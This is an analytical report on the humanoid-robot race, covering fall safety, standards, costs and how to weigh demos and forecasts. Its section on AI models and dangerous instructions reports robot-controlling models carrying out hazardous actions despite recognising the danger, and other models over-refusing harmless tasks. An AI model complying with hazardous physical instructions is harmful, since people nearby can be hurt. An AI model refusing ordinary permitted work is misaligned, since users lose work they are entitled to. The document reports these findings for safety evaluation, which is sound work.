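A company doesn't strictly need to manufacture the robot for this either. It needs the right to use the recordings, which a contract can give to the company that supplies the model. A supplier with ten partners might even get data from more kinds of buildings and robot bodies than a maker with one humanoid. But the maker has a strong negotiating position, especially if it can threaten to do what Figure did. The larger the maker's fleet, the less it needs the supplier's data from elsewhere.

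OpenAI is already collecting data without a humanoid. If each of the 100 or so data collectors in its San Francisco laboratory recorded six hours a day, 250 days a year, they would produce 150,000 hours a year. Even if only a fifth were usable, that would be more than eight times the size of ABC-130K. This data comes from a robotic arm, so it doesn't show how a humanoid keeps its balance while lifting a laundry basket. OpenAI could record that on a humanoid from Unitree or another maker, and it could train the legs in simulation, as nearly everyone else does. It needs its own design mainly if it wants hands or sensors that nobody sells, or wants to be sure that no partner can take the robots away again.

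## Which jobs come first and what safety they require

Where a company first puts its robots to work affects what they record and who is nearby when one falls. OpenAI, Tesla, XPENG and 1X have chosen very different places. The last three columns are rough judgments about the jobs, not company figures.

| Company | First workplace | Dexterity | Speed | Contact with strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
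| OpenAI | Infrastructure, factories, data centers | High for cables and tools | Moderate | Low |
| Tesla | Dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work | Moderate to high | High | Low |
| XPENG | Its own shops and industrial parks, then offices | Low | Low | High, including children |
| 1X | Homes | High | Low | Family every day, plus guests |

*ChatGPT מקבל גוף* (גינזבורג, 2026) names factories and data centers as the first sites for OpenAI's robots, which fits Altman's plan to begin with infrastructure. Data centers have flat floors and few visitors, but some of the work involves cables, and plugging one in is among the tasks AI models have done worst.

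On November 13, Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* that OpenAI had moved its robotics researchers to other teams. The move reflected new thinking about how to build general-purpose robots, now that OpenAI's general-purpose models were starting to run them. OpenAI does not appear to have cancelled the humanoid or the 2027 demo, but its August job listings may no longer be a good guide to its plans.

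For Tesla, danger is partly an advantage, because factories already keep people away from furnaces and presses. Repetition also lets engineers check one set of movements thoroughly. But a robot on a production line has to keep pace with the machines around it, and a faster arm hits harder:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A 4-kilogram arm carries 2 joules at 1 meter per second and 8 joules at 2 meters per second.

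XPENG's showroom job requires little speed or dexterity, but visitors have no safety training. A child may hug the robot's leg, or an adult may push it to see what happens.

Homes are difficult in both ways. Vargas (2026) notes in *Home robots can already walk* that 1X's NEO has hands with touch sensing and force control, but still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores. 1X reduces the danger mainly by making the robot soft and light. Mchunu (2026) puts NEO's weight at about 30 kilograms in *1X NEO Review (2026)*. If its center of mass dropped 80 centimeters, the fall would release about 235 joules, less than half the energy of a fall by XPENG's IRON.

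### Why switching a humanoid off can be dangerous

An emergency stop on a factory arm typically cuts the power to the motors, and brakes lock the joints. The arm is bolted to the floor, so it stays where it is, and a fence just beyond its reach protects everyone outside.

A two-legged robot needs power to keep its balance. Without power or brakes, its legs fold. Locking the joints helps only if the robot happens to be well balanced at that moment, and in the middle of a step it would topple stiffly. A robot 1.7 meters tall could land anywhere in a circle of about 9 square meters. If it fell like a plank with its weight spread evenly, its head would reach the floor at

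speed = √(3 × 9.8 × 1.7) ≈ 7 meters per second

or about 25 kilometers an hour. Starting from a lean of 5 degrees, the fall would take roughly 1.2 seconds, which gives a person standing nearby little time to move.

The robot could instead kneel before the power goes off. That takes a second or two, during which it depends on the same sensors, software and motors that may have caused the emergency. Its maker has to show that the robot can still kneel when other parts have failed. A wide wheeled base avoids most of the problem, which is another reason not to use legs on a flat floor.

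Robots can also keep their distance and stop when a person comes too close. But a humanoid is supposed to touch things, as an expert points out in Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion*, and a robot that must stay out of people's reach can't hand anyone a tool.

### The unfinished standard for robots that balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft, an early stage at which experts still review the text. By September 21 the standard had no publication date, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026). Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* says work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline. That points to completion in mid-2028, about half a year after Tesla plans its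 first outside deliveries.

The original proposal, in MTA's *ISO NP 25785-1*, explains why older standards don't fit:

- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, but not the risks of moving around.
- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, but excludes machines that balance.
- ISO 13482 covers service robots, but not in industry.

The new standard will close only part of this gap. It covers workplaces where public access is barred or restricted, so it should fit Tesla's industrial customers and OpenAI's data centers, but not homes or a showroom open to visitors. ISO 13482 is a closer match for those settings. In mid-2026, a revision of ISO 13482 was in the final approval phase, with requirements based on the conditions for physical contact between robots and people.

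The lack of a standard doesn't ban humanoids from working near people. In the European Union, a new Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027, and the requirements depend on how a robot is used rather than its shape. Until a suitable standard exists, makers have to demonstrate safety another way, and their customers have no common test for judging the result. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that users currently bear the risk of injury and damage when a two-legged robot falls.

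Humanoids may start working outside safety fences before the standard arrives. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expected this to happen within 18 months of October 2026. He quotes Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit, who thinks humanoid makers are about a decade behind self-driving car companies in building systems to learn from failures. iMerit has a commercial interest in that claim, but the comparison is reasonable because a home can produce as many unusual situations as a street.

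Robot makers are helping to write the rules. According to Tech Briefs, the leaders of the US delegation for ISO 25785-1 include employees of Agility and Boston Dynamics. These employees know the machines well, but their companies benefit from requirements their own robots can meet. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a broader Chinese draft plan that aims for at least 100 standards by 2028, some of them on safety.

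### The lawsuit by Figure's former safety head

Without a finished standard, much depends on a maker's own safety staff. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in federal court in California on November 21, 2025. He had warned executives that Figure's robots "were powerful enough to fracture a human skull", according to *Engineer says he was fired* (Ngo, 2025). His lawyers say Figure fired him in September, days after his most direct and best-documented complaints (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025).

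Gruendel also claims that Figure rejected several of his proposals for reducing risk because it wanted to bring a humanoid to market quickly, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says that soon after a major funding round closed, executives gutted a safety plan prepared for investors. Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed him for poor performance and would discredit the lawsuit in court.

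No ruling or settlement appears to have been publicly reported as of early December 2026, so these are still allegations. A machine strong enough for factory work can hurt someone, so the warning about skulls doesn't by itself show that Figure was careless. It matters more whether Figure turned down practical ways to reduce the danger, especially now that it tests robots in homes.

### Do AI models refuse dangerous instructions?

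A robot can also cause harm by doing exactly what someone asked. George Pappas, a robotics researcher quoted in GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer*, gives the example of pouring hot water, which is fine into a mug but not onto someone's hand.

*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading AI models on five unsafe tasks, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring ammonia and bleach into one cup. When a user asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73 percent of the time. When six of them steered the grippers of two real robot arms, they refused in 18 percent of 612 trials. Three models that set the joint angles directly refused more often, in 41 percent of 252 trials. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused in its trials on the real robot.

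One task was to stab "the thing that's not the bread", which was a doll. Stabbing a doll injures nobody, so this is the least convincing of the five tasks. But it drew the most refusals, and without it the refusal rate falls from 18 percent to about 8. Some models failed to recognize what they were handling, but that can't fully explain the low refusal rate, because naming the objects didn't raise it in simulation.

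*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) tested models on hazards that the instruction doesn't mention. For example, someone asks the robot to move a knife, and the only free surface is a child's toy box. The study gave six models 11 such tasks in six settings, from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated arm. If a model declined, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times to continue. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 percent in chat to 47 percent with the simulated arm.

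The increase came from the three models with openly available weights. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, rose from 2 to 80 percent. In every setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11 and 31 percent, and OpenAI's two models stayed at 10 percent or less. The models had flagged the hazard in 73 percent of the unsafe cases, so failure to recognize it wasn't the main problem. DeepSeek's model poured bleach into acid after noting that this would release chlorine gas and planning to mention it in its report.

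OpenAI's models were also too cautious. When they controlled a robot step by step, GPT-6.1 Sol left 20 percent of harmless tasks unfinished and GPT-6 Astra left 28 percent, though some failures came from the simulator. They declined 84 percent of the time even when there was a safe way to do a job. A data center would soon stop using a robot that refused so much ordinary work.

The two studies give very different impressions of OpenAI's models. One reason may be that Alt's test didn't include GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Sol, which never refused on the real arms. Another may be that Alt's models chose ready-made skills such as "pour" instead of steering the gripper. But when Sun and colleagues tried a similar pick-and-place interface in simulation, the refusal rate was still only 25 percent. A robot maker therefore can't rely on either result and has to test the exact model, controls and tasks it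 plans to use.

Earlier tests also found serious problems. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) gave 72 models 270 harmful instructions in a simulated patient room, and the models violated safety rules 54.4 percent of the time on average. Google DeepMind's *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025) tested whether models understand injuries and stay within a robot's physical limits. *ARC* (2026) reports that all the leading models of the time, including GPT-5, had violation rates of at least 30 percent.

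These results matter most to OpenAI if its general-purpose models will run its robots. OpenAI publishes safety reports for those models, including GPT-6 Astra, and has advertised for a robot safety engineer, but it does not appear to have published a safety plan or safety tests for robots. Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) does describe several layers of protection. The model considers whether an action is safe, and separate low-level systems handle dangers such as collisions. This doesn't prove that Google's robots are safe, but it gives outsiders specific claims to check. OpenAI has no humanoid to document yet, so the lack of published safety work is more excusable now than it would be once people work beside one.

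### Strangers who can see into the home

The first American homes should get NEO, with remote operators to help run it, by the end of 2026, according to *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* (Mielnik, 2026). An operator who uses the robot to load the dishwasher may also see the mail, the medicine on the counter and whoever walks in through its cameras. If every customer booked one hour a week, an operator working a 35-hour week would see inside 35 homes, and 10,000 customers would need almost 290 operators.

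The owner can agree to this, but a guest may not know about it. Owners may miss it too. The July 2026 podcast episode *$8K robot butler comes with hidden stranger* warned that the permission can be in a home robot's fine print. A maker can blur faces, close off rooms and show a light while someone is watching. Some of these measures get in the way of the work. For example, an operator can't sort mail that has been blurred. Recordings kept for training also remain after the operator disconnects.

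With more autonomy, fewer people would see through a robot's cameras, but the AI could still misuse them. Researchers at King's College London and Carnegie Mellon tested language models with prompts based partly on FBI reports about technology-related abuse (King's College London, *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence*). Lindahl (2025) reported that several models called it acceptable or feasible for a robot to photograph someone in a shower without consent. Those models are now old and only answered questions, so the result is weak evidence about current robots. Still, it shows why the researchers want independent safety certification, as in aviation.

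### What a slow robot costs

Safety also affects cost, because a robot that slows down near people gets less done. Suppose a factory robot costs $50,000, lasts three years and works 16 hours a day on 300 days a year. It works at 40 percent of a person's speed, the middle of the range that UBTech gave for its Walker S2. Repairs and electricity cost 20 percent of the price each year, or $30,000 in all, and one technician paid $40 an hour looks after ten robots. The cost of getting as much done as a person does in an hour is then

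$80,000 ÷ (14,400 hours × 0.4) + $4 ÷ 0.4 ≈ $24

If a worker costs $25 an hour, including taxes and benefits, the robot saves about a dollar. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Cost per hour of human-equivalent work |
|---|---|
| None | $24 |
| The robot costs $20,000 | $16 |
| It lasts only one year | $41 |
| It works one eight-hour shift a day | $38 |
| A technician looks after only five robots | $34 |
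| It works at half the speed because people are nearby | $48 |

Halving the robot's speed hurts the economics more than any other change here, because it doubles the cost of both the robot and the technician for the same work. On these assumptions, Tesla's choice to have its robots work around the clock, away from people, makes economic sense.

*Humanoid Robot Price 2026* (Hale, 2026) lists NEO's subscription at $499 a month. If a cleaner costs $30 an hour, NEO has to replace about 17 hours of cleaning a month in a home, or 33 minutes a day, to match that price. At 20 percent of human speed, that would take it 2 hours and 45 minutes a day, which is less than the four hours it can run on one charge.

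NEO was much slower in the Wall Street Journal's dishwasher test, even with a human operator. If a person needs 15 seconds for what took NEO five minutes, NEO worked at 5 percent of human speed and would have to work 11 hours a day. At $15 an hour, an operator controlling NEO for one hour a day would also cost 1X $450 a month, nearly the whole subscription.

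## What demos, production lines and deliveries each prove

Whether NEO is worth its subscription price depends on how fast it works and how often a person has to take over. Makers rarely publish either figure. Instead, they release videos, put robots on stage, open production lines and announce dates, none of which proves that a robot is useful.

The table ranks six kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest, by how much each helps a buyer judge whether a robot is worth paying for.

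| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Edited video | The robot did this at least once | Failed attempts, faster playback, an operator |
| Live demo | The body worked on the day | An operator, a rehearsed routine, a prepared stage |
| Unscripted task in a new place | The AI copes with some things it hasn't seen before | Tasks that suit the robot, slow work, too few attempts |
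| Production line | The company can build the same robot repeatedly | Actual output, and whether the robot is any use |
| Delivered robots | Somebody accepted them | Trials, buyers linked to the maker, robots in storage |
| Robots kept in paid use | A customer thinks they are worth the price | A price below cost, staff who help the robot along |

A production line is hard to place in this order because building one takes money and manufacturing skill but doesn't make the robot more capable. Figure's test in 30 rented homes is better evidence of what a robot can do than either Tesla's line or XPENG's.

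### Videos and live demos

A video can be genuine and still mislead, because the maker chooses which attempt to publish. If a robot succeeds at a task once in 20 attempts, a crew that films 50 attempts has a 92 percent chance of recording at least one success. When Tesla presented an Optimus prototype in 2022, it showed a video of the robot carrying boxes and placing a metal bar into what looked like a factory machine. Fortune (2022) reported that the robot didn't do either task live.

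A live demo prevents the maker from picking the best attempt, but it doesn't show the audience what is controlling the robot. *Tesla Demonstrated its Optimus Robot* (2024), which draws on an interview with the roboticist Christian Hubicki, distinguishes between pre-programmed, autonomous and teleoperated control. All three can look identical from a few meters away, and one robot can combine them.

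Interfering with the robot reveals more than watching it. If someone moves a cup as the robot reaches for it, a robot replaying recorded movements will still reach for the cup's old position. An autonomous robot may follow the cup, but so may a teleoperated one. Cutting the network connection would stop a remote operator, but it would also stop an autonomous robot whose AI runs in a data center. If the robot stops, an outsider would have to inspect the control room or the software to tell which kind it is.

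### The operators behind Tesla's 2024 event

At the "We, Robot" event near Los Angeles on October 10, 2024, Optimus prototypes poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. People from outside Tesla could interact with them directly for the first time. Employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of these interactions by remote control, according to The Star's *Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed people familiar with the matter. The robots walked on their own, using AI.

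Musk told the crowd that Optimus would be able to babysit, walk the dog and mow the lawn, but he didn't mention the operators in his webcast remarks. A video that appeared to come from the event showed a robot bartender acknowledging that a human was assisting it. The investor Gene Munster wrote afterwards that he had been "fooled", but he still thought the event showed the robot's potential.

One of Bloomberg's sources said Musk had asked for the robots only about three weeks earlier, which left too little time to prepare the software. The short notice explains why Tesla used operators, but not why Musk kept quiet about them.

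The event showed that Optimus's hands could pour a drink when a person helped control them, and that its AI could handle the walking. It didn't show that the robot could tend a bar on its own.

Tesla's silence in 2024 also made people more suspicious of later demos. In December 2025, an Optimus handing out water bottles in Miami knocked some over, raised both hands toward its head and fell backward. Some viewers guessed that an operator had been taking off a headset. The gesture fits that guess, but the cause is unknown and Tesla didn't respond to questions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough*).

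Two months earlier, Musk had said that a video of Optimus practicing martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement. If that is true, nobody was controlling the robot remotely, but it could still have been performing a fixed routine, since a network trained to reproduce one set of kicks is also AI.

### What the cut in IRON's leg proved

In November 2025, XPENG's IRON walked so smoothly that thousands of people online accused the company of hiding a woman in the suit. Tesla had set a precedent in 2021 by introducing Optimus with a person in a bodysuit. Within 24 hours, an XPENG engineer cut open the covering on IRON's leg in front of reporters. The cut exposed the wiring and metal frame, and the robot then walked off the stage, according to newmobility.news' *Xpeng cuts open Iron robot on stage* (2025).

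Cutting open the robot's leg showed that there was no person inside, but it couldn't show whether the robot was choosing its own steps, repeating a recorded walk or following an operator's commands. Newmobility.news pointed out that XPENG had tightly choreographed the demonstrations and that no raw footage of the robot away from the stage had appeared.

According to *XPENG's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026), XPENG's AI Day a year later was less scripted because audience members could ask IRON whatever they liked. A stricter test would have been to let someone hand the robot an unfamiliar object and ask it to do something with the object.

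In an unscripted task, the robot doesn't follow a pre-programmed sequence of movements, and no one controls it remotely. Most tricks that work on a stage won't work if the robot has to do such tasks in a place it has never seen. The maker can still choose easy tasks, or stop testing after a day of good results.

### Why line capacity is not output

Line capacity is the number of robots a production line is designed to make, not the number it has made. Tesla's capacity of a million robots a year is about 19,000 a week, which Musk rounds up to 20,000. To reach that, the Fremont factory would have to finish a robot every 32 seconds without ever stopping. Its managers aimed to make a little over 1,000 a week by the end of 2026.

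XPENG gave no capacity when it opened its line, but Faisal reports that the company designed it to finish one robot every 2.5 minutes. A year has 525,600 minutes, so a line that never stopped would make about 210,000 robots. Real lines stop for nights, repairs and missing parts, and some robots fail inspection:

robots per year = scheduled minutes × share of that time the line runs × share of robots that pass ÷ minutes per robot

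Suppose XPENG runs two eight-hour shifts, five days a week, for 50 weeks, or 240,000 scheduled minutes. If the line runs for 80 percent of that time and 90 percent of the robots pass, it would produce about 69,000 passing robots, a third of the theoretical maximum.

Even 69,000 would be large for today's market. Counterpoint counted a little over 22,000 humanoids shipped by all makers in the first half of 2026. For the next year or two, XPENG is more likely to run short of customers than of production capacity.

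The 2.5 minutes is the interval between finished robots. Each robot takes much longer to build, but the line works on many at once. A slow step therefore needs more stations working in parallel. If the final tests take two hours per robot, for example, XPENG would need 48 test stations to keep up, and with only 24 the whole line would run at half speed.

On the assumptions above, XPENG would need about 15 such lines to reach its goal of making a million robots a year by 2030. In November 2025, He Xiaopeng told investors about that goal, according to *Xpeng's Third-Quarter Loss Shrinks 79%* (Huang, 2025).

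Tesla has been late to reach a planned production rate before. Musk wanted to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017, but Tesla didn't reach that rate until the summer of 2018, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk predicts 'agonizingly slow' Cybercab and Optimus rollout*. Tesla was about half a year late even though it could build the car largely with parts from established suppliers. In January 2026, Musk predicted an "agonizingly slow" start to Optimus production.

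The hardest part of production comes after the line opens. An IRON walked off XPENG's line in September, but mass production isn't due until January. In late November, He Xiaopeng was still reporting that the first unit had cleared production validation, according to Gasgoo. 魏 (2026), in *IRON走下产线，小鹏把汽车能力装进另一种智能体*, argues that only data can fill the gap between starting a line and mass production. The relevant figures include the share of robots that pass inspection the first time, the consistency of the main parts and the cost per robot. Neither Tesla nor XPENG appears to have published them.

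### Deliveries, and robots that stay at work

A delivery is stronger evidence because someone outside the company has to take the robot, so a maker's use of its own robots, such as XPENG's in its showrooms, counts for less.

Claims about a maker's own factory are particularly hard to check. In June 2024, Tesla said that two Optimus robots were doing factory tasks autonomously. In January 2026, Musk told investors that Optimus was "not in usage in our factories in a material way", according to Electrek's *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing 'useful work' at Tesla* (2026). Electrek presents this as contradicting earlier claims. Both statements could be true, because two robots doing basic tasks are not material use, but many people who read the 2024 claim will have imagined more than that.

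XPENG says IRON already helps make other IRONs, according to *China's Humanoid Robots Are Walking Off The Assembly Line On Their Own* (Richman, 2026). The claim doesn't include the number of robots, hours or tasks, so it is about as informative as Tesla's was in 2024.

A customer who keeps paying after several months has seen the robot fail and still wants it. Agility's Digit, which GXO has paid for since 2024, is the closest example in the West. But a large company may also pay to learn about the technology, and Digit has averaged fewer than 300 boxes a day, which suggests that GXO wasn't only buying labor. Outsiders would need the figures 魏 lists for robots in service to tell the two motives apart: task success rate, running time between faults, how often people take over, repair time and upkeep cost.

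### Announced dates and what happened

Musk hedges many of his forecasts. In July 2024 he posted a plan for outside customers in 2026 that included the word "hopefully", according to Morris (2024), in *Tesla's humanoid robots are going to arrive a bit later*. In January 2025 he called a similar date a "very rough guess", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was more definite about Tesla's own factories, saying that same month that he was confident several thousand robots would be doing useful things by the end of the year.

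The forecasts for 2025 also grew as the year approached. In June 2024, Musk expected one or two thousand robots to be working in Tesla's factories in 2025, and by January 2025 Tesla planned internally to build roughly 10,000. Tesla dropped the plan that summer, according to CleanTechnica's *Tesla Optimus Plans Evaporated* (2025), which cites The Information. Nearly eight months into the year, Tesla had built only a few hundred against a target of 5,000, according to Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025). Electrek, in its review of the year, saw no evidence of even hundreds of robots.

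The table's earliest forecast comes from *Musk wants to start selling Tesla's A.I.-powered humanoid robot next year* (Hetzner, 2022). *Tesla to have humanoid robots for internal use by next year* (Business Standard, 2024) gives the dates from April 2024, and *Tesla reveals $2 billion investment in Elon Musk's xAI* (Mathews, 2026) reports what Musk said at the World Economic Forum in Davos. XPENG's original production date comes from *XPENG unveils next-generation humanoid robot IRON* (Monika).

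| Company | Date of forecast | Forecast | Outcome by early December 2026 | Source of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | March 2022 | Possible market launch in 2023 | Missed | Hetzner |
| Tesla | Autumn 2022 | People can probably buy an Optimus within three to five years | Open until autumn 2027 | Fortune |
| Tesla | April 2024 | Factory tasks by the end of 2024, possible sales by the end of 2025 | Postponed in July 2024; no sales in 2025 | Business Standard |
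| Tesla | July 2024 | High production for other companies in 2026 | No deliveries to other companies | Morris |
| Tesla | January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | A few hundred by August 2025 | Electrek |
| Tesla | January 2025 | Outside sales in the second half of 2026 | Now expected around the end of 2027 | Fortune |
| Tesla | January 2026 | Start of production before the end of 2026 | Met in October | Electrek |
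| Tesla | January 2026 | Sales by the end of 2027 | Open | Mathews |
| XPENG | November 2025 | Large-scale production by the end of 2026 | Now due to start in January 2027 | Monika |
| XPENG | September 2026 | Sales and deliveries in 2027 | Open | Xinhua |
| 1X | October 2025 | First US home deliveries in 2026 | Still expected by the end of the year | 1X |

Figure isn't in the table because the best records of its progress, from BMW and the rented homes, are results rather than forecasts.

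Between April 2024 and January 2026, Musk's date for outside sales moved from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. It slipped 24 months in 21 months, so customers were no closer to getting a robot. The date has since held for almost a year, which is a small point in Tesla's favor. But Musk made the promise more modest in October, when he specified deliveries to other companies and told investors not to expect large sales in 2027. Tesla also started production when it said it would, though that was largely under its own control.

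XPENG's delay of about a month looks trivial by comparison. The change in wording matters more, from "large-scale production" in the company's 2025 promise to the start of "hardware mass production" now. XPENG gave no number of robots for either, so it could meet the January date with a few dozen.

### What OpenAI would have to disclose

OpenAI has given itself an easier target than either company, since "a cool demo" could be any of the first three kinds of evidence in the ranking. For the demo to count as evidence that OpenAI is catching up, the company would have to disclose at least five things:

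- **Autonomy:** which movements the AI chose during the demo, which ones engineers had programmed, and whether the AI ran on the robot or in a data center.
- **Attempts:** how many times the robot tried each task, including failures and rehearsals.
- **Human help:** every time a person steered the robot, told it what to do next, reset an object or stopped it for safety.
- **Surroundings:** whether the room and objects were new to the robot, and who chose them.
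- **Speed:** how long each task took in real time, compared with a person.

Speed matters especially for OpenAI because even the best general-purpose model has taken about half an hour for each hard task it completed on a real robot. A video played at ten times normal speed would show that in about three minutes.

The number of attempts determines how much a success is worth. If a robot succeeds *n* times in a row, a cautious reader can ask how low its true success rate could be for such a run to still happen one time in 20:

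lowest plausible rate = 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Successes in a row | Lowest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |

One perfect performance on stage therefore proves very little. Five perfect performances in a row, each in a different stranger's home, would suggest that OpenAI's robot was near the 56 percent that Figure reported in September 2026, if the tasks were as hard and OpenAI had set the number of attempts in advance. Figure will probably have improved by the time OpenAI shows anything, so OpenAI should compare its robot with the best results of 2027.

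OpenAI should also say who made the body. A demo on a Unitree robot could be excellent evidence for Altman's view that the brain matters most, but it wouldn't show that OpenAI can build a humanoid. If OpenAI made the body itself, viewers would still need to know how many it has built.

Tesla's promised Optimus video deserves the same scrutiny. In October, Musk said it would convince viewers that what they see is what they get, according to *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026). If Tesla publishes the number of attempts and lets an outsider choose the objects, the video could be stronger evidence than most live demos.

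A demo of a few minutes can't show whether a robot's hands will last. OpenAI could test that cheaply by filming one robot at work for a month and publishing its repair log.
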